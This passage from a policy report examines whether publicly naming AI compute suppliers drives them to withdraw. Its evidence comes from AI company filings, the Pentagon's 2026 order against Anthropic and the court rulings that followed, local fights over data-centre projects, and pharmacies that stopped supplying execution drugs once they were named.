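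IBTimes UK describes the overall total as "redacted" in the October filing, but it may have been blank. Companies often leave figures out of a first public S-1 and fill them in later, and the amended filing gave a total two weeks afterwards. If so, the gap had nothing to do with protecting suppliers.

### What the filings show about withdrawal

Of the companies named, SpaceX is the most useful test. It has no known stake in Anthropic, it can leave cheaply from 2027, and its AI business sells Grok, a rival to Claude. Musk had also attacked Anthropic publicly, writing on X in February that Claude hated several groups of people and calling this "misanthropic and evil". If embarrassment about a customer were enough to make a large supplier withdraw, SpaceX would probably have withdrawn. Instead, it published the terms and then sold Anthropic much more compute.

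Other named suppliers had financial reasons to stay. AllMind notes that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, in a deal that included a $30 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Microsoft is also both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier, and received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. A supplier that owns part of its customer would lose sales and hurt its own investment by leaving, so its decision to stay is weak evidence of whether it minds being named.

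The October filing has also had little time to drive suppliers away. There is no report of a named supplier leaving in the six weeks since, but SpaceX could not have cancelled in that time. The five months between the two filings are better evidence, because SpaceX could have refused to expand its contract but agreed to expand it.

Anthropic's filing would not name a supplier that turned the company down to avoid being named. Some suppliers signed after June 1, when they knew that an S-1 was coming. This is some evidence that the filing didn't deter suppliers, but it doesn't show how many others declined. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has. That shortage doesn't show that suppliers refused, because other developers are short of compute too, and chips can be scarce even if no supplier fears publicity.

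Now that both companies are listed, an early exit by a large supplier would be easier to spot, because a listed company must normally report within four business days if a material contract outside its ordinary business ends early. The rule doesn't cover a contract that expires without renewal or one that the supplier never signed, so suppliers could still withdraw in either way without public notice.

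The rule on material contracts also leaves out small suppliers, which are the ones most relevant to the objection. A host with a $1 million contract would have been too small to mention, and the companies in Anthropic's filing all resemble the large cloud firm in the invented example, not the small host that would leave. The filings are therefore good evidence that large suppliers tolerate being named, but almost no evidence about small ones.

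An audit could also burden a supplier in a way that a filing doesn't, because an auditor may examine who can enter the supplier's buildings, while investors learn its name and the price. SpaceX's willingness to publish a price is therefore weak evidence that it would welcome an inspection.

### Rivalry as a reason to leave

Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell AI products that compete with Claude, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that its dependence on such suppliers is a reason for Anthropic Direct. Apart from disclosure, a supplier that also builds models has a motive to cut off a competitor, because it may need the chips itself or may not want to help a rival that is winning its customers. The Pentagon's order that suppliers stop dealing with Anthropic gives them another motive unrelated to auditors.

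While training Grok 5 at Colossus II, SpaceX told its investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its obligations to Anthropic. If it later ran short, the 90-day clause would let it take the capacity back. So notice from SpaceX in 2027 would not by itself support the withdrawal objection. The timing might help to show the motive, since a supplier that disliked exposure would probably leave soon after publication, while a rival would be more likely to leave when it needed the chips.

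The filing may also have given suppliers a reason to worry about Anthropic's finances. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts with stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace, about $46 billion. If a supplier left for this reason, disclosure would have driven it away, but by revealing Anthropic's finances rather than the supplier's name.

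Anthropic Direct reduces the risk from rivals but could give more weight to the objection that naming suppliers drives them away. Under the programme, other companies provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day. Some of them may be smaller and less well known than Amazon or Google. Because copies of the weights will probably be in those data centres, an auditor checking physical security would have more reason to ask for the companies' names.

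### The AUDIT AI Act

A bill in Congress could put more of these names into public filings. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence (AUDIT AI) Act on November 19, 2026. The bill covers what companies tell investors and, despite its name, doesn't create safety audits. The SEC would have 180 days to write the detailed rules (Faisal, 2026, *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*).

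The sponsors' main concern is debt that investors can't easily see. Listed companies outside finance would have to identify their AI joint ventures, the separate entities that hold project debts, and other major financing arrangements. Mark Warner, the lead sponsor, worries about suppliers that invest in their own customers and how far a setback in AI investment could spread.

The bill leaves details to the SEC, which could use them to require companies to name their suppliers. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) lists "major counterparties" among the disclosures the SEC might require, and the arrangements covered could include leases and guarantees. If the SEC required counterparties' names, a hosting provider with a large lease could appear in its customer's annual report, and a listed host might have to name a tenant it now keeps anonymous. Nvidia's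 lease in Nueces County is the kind of arrangement the rules might cover.

Companies with significant AI exposure would also have to add a section on AI risks to their annual reports, including how much they depend on a few compute providers. A company could probably do this without naming them, for example by reporting that two providers supply 80% of its compute. So the bill doesn't by itself require a list of suppliers, and might never lead to one.

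The SEC is already pressing for fuller disclosure under existing rules. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on October 30 that the agency would act where companies' AI disclosures fell short. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to explain any investment in their own customers and to check what they say about dependence on a few customers. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise naming a large supplier or customer even if the bill fails.

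The bill had no number when Faisal wrote about it on November 22, and Warner wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation first. Because the bill covers only public companies, it would not require OpenAI to disclose its financing arrangements until OpenAI sells shares to the public.

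## The Pentagon's order that suppliers stop dealing with Anthropic

Being known as a supplier is riskier when someone powerful wants the supplier to leave. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every company that did business with the US military to stop doing business with Anthropic. The order covered several of Anthropic's largest compute suppliers, whose names were already public.

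### The dispute and the order

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

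On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth posted an order on X. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

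Read literally, the order covered sales to Anthropic as well as purchases from it. Amazon could not have rented servers to Anthropic while also running computers for the Pentagon. Hegseth made no exception for work unrelated to the military. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude but gave companies no transition period. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* reported the order literally, as requiring anyone seeking military business to cut ties with Anthropic.

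### What the law allowed

Hegseth's post cited no statute. The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower and relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law lets the Defense Secretary exclude a company from supplying national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, to guard against an adversary who might sabotage or subvert them. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported that Hegseth told lawmakers no such measures were available. The court later found that he had not discussed any such measures.

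Before the letter arrived, lawyers who advise government contractors noticed that the post went further than the statute. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, pointed out that section 3252 covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compared the order with the ban on Huawei equipment, which applies to contractors even in their private business. Congress had written that ban into law but had passed nothing comparable about Anthropic. After the letter arrived, Anthropic told customers that the designation could not limit business relationships unrelated to a company's own Pentagon contracts.

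Even an order without a legal basis can frighten companies, though. Mortlock and colleagues warned that this one "could be enforced informally", and that the Pentagon might threaten to designate companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, similarly pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could punish a company by not hiring it again.

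### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
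| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |
| Effect now | None, because of a permanent injunction | The Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in its work |

Judge Lin temporarily blocked Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26. Her injunction, Lin (2026), took effect a week later, when the order had stood for about five weeks, and left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI companies. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and the government's lawyers had earlier refused to agree to an injunction against it.

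The Washington court read its statute more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was aimed at subversion and deception.

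Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The Pentagon is moving away from Claude and announced in June that it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune 2026).

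The surviving designation restricts what contractors use when they work for the government. It gives the Pentagon no grounds to stop a company from selling chips or renting servers to Anthropic.

### What the suppliers did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply compute to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own customers, and all three stayed. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company "can continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. Amazon kept offering Claude for other work but would help customers move Pentagon workloads to other models on its cloud, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*.

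Google, AWS and Microsoft all waited for the formal designation before commenting, and then did so through spokespeople answering reporters. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* noted that none of them issued a public statement. Their caution suggests they took the threat seriously. Still, they commented in the first days of March, when Hegseth's order was, by its wording, in force, and there is no report that any of them cut off Anthropic in the week before the formal letter.

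The comments were mostly about selling Claude, so later contracts are better evidence of how compute suppliers reacted. Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military, all made new deals with Anthropic in April and May. Judge Lin had already blocked the order by then, so these deals show that the suppliers weren't scared off for good, but not that they would have signed while it was in effect. Nvidia doesn't appear to have commented on the order, but Anthropic still named it as a supplier in October.

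The companies known to have pulled back from Anthropic were its customers. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI company. An unnamed partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

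Lockheed could swap one model for another at little cost, but dropping Anthropic would have cost the cloud companies billions of dollars in sales. Google and Amazon also had stakes in Anthropic to protect, which its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists as at least 10% each. The dispute did not make Anthropic a less attractive customer. The Washington court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

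### How pressure turns a known supplier into a lost one

To make a supplier stop dealing with an AI developer, a government needs to know who the supplier is and to control something the supplier values more than its contract with the developer. The Pentagon had leverage over Amazon and Microsoft because it was their customer. A bank, a regulator or a very large commercial customer could also press a supplier. In a 2024 Supreme Court case that Judge Lin cited, the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it, and the Court let the claim go ahead.

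In the rule for when a supplier leaves, this pressure raises L, the loss if the supplier's name leaks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a host earns $1 million from its contract with an AI developer and $10 million from military customers, and that there is a 20% chance the Pentagon would cut it off if it learned of the contract. Then L is $2 million. Ignoring the costs of the audit and of leaving, the host stays as long as the chance that the Pentagon finds out is below 50%. An audit that raised that chance from 10% to 60% would drive it away. A cloud company earning $2 billion from the developer and $1 billion from the military would stay even if the Pentagon were certain to find out and cut it off.

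The order shows a plausible way that naming suppliers could drive them away. The big suppliers stayed, but that doesn't rule this out, because they had so much to lose by leaving. An audit would have made no difference to them, though. Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic had been public for years, and Hegseth didn't need a list of suppliers because his order applied to every company with military business.

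The Pentagon does need suppliers' names to enforce such an order, but it has easier ways to get them than from an auditor's files. Contractors have already received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon could use a similar form to ask contractors whether they sell to Anthropic. That would identify a host with its own military contracts, but it might miss one whose only tie to the military is through a tenant.

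An audit adds more risk for suppliers if the results go to the government that is pressuring them. That risk is small under the Illinois Act, but the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department ask for the materials behind some audits. Offices in that department were removing Anthropic's products from their systems within days of Trump's directive. A supplier might reasonably worry about a federal audit file even if it trusted the auditor.

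The September ruling may also have made threats against suppliers more credible. National Law Review points out that, on the court's reading, a software provider could count as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Cloud providers can do that too, so the Pentagon could try to designate one as a risk to punish it for serving Anthropic, although it would still have to justify the designation on security grounds. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that its ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor".

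### Smaller and unnamed suppliers

Small suppliers might have reacted differently. Microsoft had lawyers who could study the designation and conclude that most of its business with Anthropic was safe. A small host would have depended on outside advice, and several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that military contractors might do best to reconsider working with Anthropic. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products because they can't tell which uses the ban covers. A host with the same doubts might drop a lease with Anthropic, particularly if it had no shares in the company to protect.

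There is no public evidence that a small compute supplier left because of the order. Anthropic had a strong reason to produce some, because it had to show the court that it was being harmed. Judge Lin's account of the harm mentions military contractors, worried investors and more than a hundred alarmed business customers who contacted Anthropic, but no lost compute supplier. That is modest evidence that none of any size left, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and may not have wanted to reveal a weakness in its supply. It may also never have learned why a host it approached turned it down.

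Some smaller companies, including Hut 8, TeraWulf and Lambda, have moved toward Anthropic since the order. None is as large or as well protected as Amazon, but their contracts with Anthropic are worth billions of dollars, and the Pentagon's threat matters little to a company that does no military work. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a host with a small AI contract and a large military customer would respond, and that is the kind of supplier most likely to give in.

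## Data-centre projects whose backers were named to local communities

Being named can also expose a supplier to local opposition. A new data centre needs land, power and usually a vote by local officials, and residents who learn who is behind a project can press the officials to refuse it or the company to drop it. In 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and Amazon reportedly left one in Tucson, Arizona, each within five months of the public learning of its involvement. Neither site had a known link to a particular AI developer, but both companies supply such developers. Being named in the local news also exposes a company much more than being named to an auditor.

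### Code names and secrecy agreements

A company planning a data centre typically approaches a town's economic development office while still comparing sites, as Saxena (2026) reported in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* It often asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and the project then goes by a code name, such as "Project Nova" in Caledonia or "Project Blue" in Tucson. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, at least five state senators and every member of the development board that negotiated one deal signed NDAs, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites a count by researchers in Virginia, who found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre.

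Companies give several reasons for wanting secrecy. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce argued in FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* that landowners raise their prices once they know a rich company needs their parcel. Companies also don't want rivals to learn where they plan to expand, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, and they may want to hide their financing, engineering designs or the names of possible tenants.

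Most of these reasons fade once the company has bought the land and won its permits. They explain why a company would hide its name for a year or two, but they give a host with a working building little reason to drop a customer because an auditor knows about the lease. The main exception is the need to keep tenants' names secret, since a competitor can use them at any time.

### Caledonia, Wisconsin

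The Caledonia project became public in July 2025 without the name of the company behind it. The plan required the village to rezone 244 acres of farmland near a power plant, and some residents objected that month, citing the environment and the character of the village, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Seeks Data Center in Caledonia* (2025). When more than a dozen people spoke against the plan on September 9, state senator Chris Larson pointed out that they still didn't know who would build it.

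Village president Tom Weatherston then named Microsoft to a television station. Microsoft said it had "nothing to share at this time" (TMJ4, *Microsoft behind newly proposed Caledonia data center*), but it confirmed its role on September 23 (FOX6, *Microsoft reveals Caledonia data center plans; residents raise concerns*).

Six days later the village's Plan Commission met in an overcrowded hall. Laude (2025), in *The Moment That May Have Forced Microsoft out of Caledonia*, counted 49 speakers, of whom 39 opposed the project and nine supported it. Eight of the nine supporters represented organisations with an interest in the project. The commission still approved the rezoning by 5 votes to 2. On October 8, before the village board could take its final vote, Microsoft gave up the site, citing "community feedback".

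Opposition to the Caledonia data centre grew after Microsoft identified itself as the backer, but the project also faced its first vote then, and the reported complaints were mostly about things other than the company. Residents talked about green space, the spread of industry and a lack of transparency. Trustee Fran Martin complained that regional development bodies had planned the project for over a year, while she had learned the applicant's name only that week. After Microsoft withdrew, she told Wisconsin Public Radio, "I have nothing against Microsoft", and said she was open to discussing another site (*Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center*, 2025).

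Events in Mount Pleasant, also in Racine County, make it harder to attribute local opposition to naming the company. In January 2026 its village board unanimously approved 15 more Microsoft data centres, worth over $13 billion, with little pushback (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026), even though residents knew the company was Microsoft. Officials thought the difference might be location and planning, because the village had already set the land aside for large-scale industry, according to FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition*.

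The Mount Pleasant expansion may not be a replacement for the Caledonia project, because Microsoft bought the Mount Pleasant land in 2023 and 2024 and might have built there anyway. Still, Microsoft lost little capacity in the short run. It planned to build three buildings in Caledonia one after another, taking about four years each, so the first would have opened around 2030. In October 2026, Mount Pleasant's planners backed a revised plan with fewer buildings but a larger footprint, according to *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026).

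### Project Blue, Tucson

Amazon's name was better protected than Microsoft's. In 2023 Pima County, which includes Tucson, agreed to keep the company's role secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. If anyone requested the records, the county would give the company 10 days' notice so that it could ask a court to block their release, according to AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site that obtained the agreement. The Illinois audit law does not give suppliers this kind of notice.

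On June 17, 2025, the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell 290 acres to Beale Infrastructure, the company developing the site. The public had learned the developer's name only shortly before the vote, according to KGUN 9's *Pima Supes want less secrecy in business deals*, and still didn't know who would use the data centre. On July 21 AZ Luminaria identified the user as Amazon Web Services, after obtaining a one-page county profile from 2023 through a public records request. The county administrator said that officials should have redacted the name. The chance of a leak, p, therefore has to include mistakes in redaction.

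Amazon's name became public two weeks before the project's most important defeat. In August the Tucson City Council unanimously refused to annex the land, which also meant refusing to supply the site with city water. Two council members had already said they firmly opposed the project, whichever company was involved. Amazon attracted some anger, but the public outcry focused on water, energy and the initial secrecy, AZ Luminaria reported.

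Beale, by then publicly known as the developer, stayed. It kept the project under county jurisdiction and switched to a closed-loop air-cooling system that uses much less water. The original plan would have used about 1,910 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year across two sites, according to the City of Tucson. Beale now expects the current site to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Opponents kept objecting to the project's demand for electricity.

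In December 2025 the Arizona Daily Star reported that Amazon had left the project. One of its three anonymous sources said, "Amazon is out because they can't live with air cooling", and the sources said that Beale was negotiating with Meta to replace it. On this account, local opposition drove Amazon away indirectly. The council refused to supply water, so Beale changed the cooling system, and the new system didn't suit Amazon's operations. This could have happened even if Amazon had never been named.

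Amazon may have had other reasons, and it may never have been firmly committed. Beale said in the autumn that it had no agreements with Amazon. Amazon described its work in Arizona as standard due diligence that it had "previously" carried out. There is no report that Amazon moved the planned capacity to another site.

The project survived. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that Arizona's utility regulator had approved the project's power deal by 4 votes to 1 and that Beale hoped to begin operating in 2027. Work on the site had begun by spring 2026. Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026) reports that Beale now says it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028.

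The withdrawal objection predicts that suppliers will leave if they are named. Beale would be the hosting provider and Amazon its customer, so in that case the supplier stayed after the public learned its name, and the customer left. In Caledonia, Microsoft gave up a location, but there is no sign that it dropped a customer.

### A small supplier that did leave

The case of a much smaller company in Tucson supports the objection better. In May 2026 the city objected to Project Blue's contractor using city water for dust control and revoked the contractor's construction water meter. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reports that a local recycling and green-waste business said in July that it had stopped providing water to the construction crews after public backlash.

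This business sold water, not compute, but it is the clearest example in either city of a supplier dropping a customer because of public anger. The rule for when a supplier leaves may explain this. A recycling business probably relies on local goodwill, so L, its loss from being known as a supplier, could be large compared with its profit from supplying one construction site. A small host that depends on its neighbours or other local customers could make the same choice.

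The backlash also came after the sales became public, and an auditor bound to secrecy would not have made them public. The case therefore supports the claim that public exposure leads to withdrawal, but not the claim that an audit would lead to exposure.

### When opposition works

Residents have the most power before officials approve a project. Hundreds of people attended a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in October 2025 to oppose a 1.3-gigawatt campus, but the city had already signed an agreement with the builder, Vantage Data Centers. The city's mayor still expected groundbreaking within weeks. In Rapides Parish, officials negotiated Applied Digital's project in secret before the public learned of it, and the company has begun clearing the site.

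Most of an AI developer's existing hosts already have approval, as in Port Washington. If an audit revealed one of them, its neighbours could protest, but they might have no vote to influence until the host wanted to expand. A host still seeking approval would have more to lose, particularly if residents objected to AI and not just to a large industrial building.

Some companies now identify themselves early. KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that SpaceX publicly identified its proposed Colossus 3 campus in Cochise County, Arizona, before any local vote. The county's planning commission is due to vote on December 9. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana won a data centre without signing any NDAs. These cases show that publicity does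 not always stop a project, although companies that expect a friendly reception may be more willing to accept it.

A name can still matter because residents can use it to check how a company has behaved elsewhere. Rocque Perez, a Tucson council member, said the big technology companies had "very different records" on workers' rights, privacy and the environment. People in Cochise County can look at SpaceX's gas turbines in Mississippi, where the NAACP is suing on behalf of residents who complain of noise and emissions. Such a record could raise L for one supplier without changing it for another.

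Counts of failed projects don't isolate the effect of naming the backers. Data Center Watch, a group funded by an AI company, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of US data-centre projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Without a matching total for approved projects, these figures don't give a failure rate. They also don't show how many projects failed after the public learned who was behind them, or how many would have failed anyway.

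### Limits on secrecy agreements

Project Blue led Pima County and Tucson to change their rules. In September 2025 the county began requiring officials to disclose a company's name before any public vote on its project. The county's NDAs now initially last 180 days and can be extended, while Tucson's policy allows three years, according to AZ Luminaria.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to restrict non-disclosure agreements for data centres, but only Delaware's had cleared the legislature by August 21, 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Utah's bill would have made such agreements void and forced officials to publish any they signed (Utah Legislature, *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments*, 2026), but it stopped in the Senate Rules Committee. Wyoming lawmakers quickly rejected a broader bill. In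 August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, acting without the legislature, banned agencies he oversees from making these agreements on data-centre projects.

A Minnesota bill, *SF 4548* (2026), would ban local elected officials from entering certain nondisclosure agreements. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* reports that one House amendment limited a similar bill to projects with local public financing, and another extended it to school districts and other local bodies.

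Residents and campaigners argue that secrecy keeps the public out until it is too late to change anything. Annie Harala, a county commissioner in Minnesota, signed an NDA about a data-centre project without knowing that it was Google's. She called this "a breach of trust" in FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'* and now supports a ban.

Officials who defend NDAs say that companies would otherwise tell them less. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told reporters that NDAs let her agency be "more forthcoming". The argument has some merit, since a ban on NDAs stops officials from promising secrecy but doesn't necessarily make a company reveal its plans. Similarly, auditors may learn more from suppliers if they can promise confidentiality.

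Microsoft pledged in March 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments, and Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, Saxena reported. OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The pledges don't always bind partners and contractors, and one OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A small hosting provider could therefore remain anonymous even if its largest customer had given up NDAs.

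If other places adopt rules like Pima County's, companies seeking approval for new data centres will often have been publicly named before an auditor sees their contracts. An audit would then add very little to p. The rules wouldn't affect a host renting out space in an existing building that needs no new approval, so the auditor's confidentiality terms would matter more for that host.

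## Execution-drug suppliers who were named in the United States

The clearest cases of suppliers leaving after being named come from US executions. Several pharmacies that had secretly sold drugs for lethal injections stopped once the public found out. Legislatures and courts then had to decide whether the remaining suppliers' names should stay secret. Some of the court cases were about naming suppliers only to a few lawyers, which is the nearest parallel to naming them to an auditor.

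Pharmacies took up this trade because manufacturers had abandoned it. Most states used to begin executions with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, but in early 2011 its only US manufacturer, Hospira, announced that it would stop making it. *The Supply-Side Attack on Lethal Injection and the Rise of Execution Secrecy* (Fan, 2015) describes how Reprieve, a British group opposed to the death penalty, targeted alternative sources. It released the address and phone number of one small British wholesaler and organised shareholders of Lundbeck, a Danish company that made the sedative pentobarbital. Lundbeck fell from 17th to 40th in a ranking of Danish companies, a pension fund sold its shares, and the company made its distributors promise not to sell the drug for executions.

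Lundbeck gave in even though it was a large company. Executions can only have been a tiny part of its sales, so it had little to lose by stopping those sales. This suggests Amazon and Google stayed with Anthropic because of the money they had at stake, not simply because they were big.

States then turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Most are small, and state boards regulate them more loosely than the federal government regulates manufacturers.

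### The pharmacies that stopped selling

In 2013 Texas responded to a public records request by naming its execution-drug supplier, the Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy, near Houston. The pharmacist, Joseph Lavoi, wrote to the prison department that he had expected the sale to stay "on the 'down low'" and was now "in the middle of a firestorm" (Nicholson, 2014, *Texas Won't Have to Identify Its Execution-Drug Supplier After All*). He stopped supplying the state and demanded his drugs back. Texas refused, but the drugs were due to expire on April 1, 2014, so it needed another pharmacy. By late March it had found one and was fighting in court to keep its name secret.

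Missouri lost its supplier at about the same time. It had been buying pentobarbital from the Apothecary Shoppe in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which sold the drug for three executions before it had a Missouri licence, according to KBIA, a public radio station. In January 2014 a Kansas City newspaper identified the pharmacy as the likely supplier (The Pitch, *Oklahoma pharmacy capitulates, won’t supply Missouri with execution drug*). Michael Taylor, a prisoner due to die on February 26, sued to stop the sale, and the pharmacy settled by agreeing not to supply his execution (CBS News, *Tulsa pharmacy agrees not to provide execution drug*). Both the lawsuit and bad publicity contributed to its exit, but Taylor could hardly have sued a pharmacy he couldn't identify, so the lawsuit was also a result of exposure.

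Mississippi bought pentobarbital in 2012 from Brister Brothers, a pharmacy in Grenada. Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center, which represents prisoners, learned the name through a records request. According to The Commercial Dispatch, the state's lawyers said that Brister Brothers then refused to sell any more, and that the drugmaker supplying the pharmacy cut it off. If so, a supplier that is named can lose its own suppliers. But the state's lawyers were arguing for secrecy at the time, and the prisoners' side said the state had offered no proof.

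The most recent example also comes from a state seeking secrecy. A Tennessee prison employee said in a sworn statement that a supplier stopped communicating with the state's corrections department in 2024 after its identity came out, according to Boston 25 News' *Tennessee seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting drug*.

It is less clear whether being named drove away two other Texas suppliers. BuzzFeed News named Greenpark, a Houston pharmacy, in late 2018, and by some point in 2019 Texas was buying from another pharmacy, Rite-Away. Greenpark may have quit because it was named, but Texas may also have switched for its own reasons. NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024) named Rite-Away, which had made the drug until at least late 2023 but may have stopped before NPR named it.

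Stigma seems to have driven these pharmacies away mainly by threatening their ordinary business. The Texas prison department's own experts admitted that compounding pharmacies typically stop making execution drugs after the public identifies them, because of negative publicity and worries about sales. In Missouri, the prisoners and the state largely agreed on this. The prisoners complained that secrecy stopped the pharmacy's customers, its professional associations and the doctors who referred patients to it from boycotting or censuring it. A small pharmacy depends on all these groups and could lose far more from their disapproval than it earned from the state.

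### Missouri's fight to hide M7

In December 2013, before the Tulsa pharmacy's exit, a federal trial judge ordered Missouri to give the names of its pharmacist, testing laboratory and prescribing doctor to just two of the prisoners' lawyers. The lawyers had to keep the names confidential "other than as needed to do the investigation". They warned that they could hardly ask about a pharmacy without hinting at its role in executions, and the judge conceded that there might be "no way" to keep the names confidential.

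The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, blocked the order by 7 votes to 3 (*In re Lombardi*, 2014). Its main reason was that the prisoners had not proposed a better method of execution, so in the majority's view they had no valid claim for which the names would matter. The court also accepted that the state, which feared that investigating the suppliers would expose them and end the supply, had no other adequate way to prevent that harm.

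By then, the trial judge had already emailed the pharmacy's and laboratory's names to the prisoners' lawyers, unaware that the appeals court had paused her order. She later told them to delete the email and withdrew from the case. Even when disclosure is limited to two people, officials handling the names may leak them by mistake.

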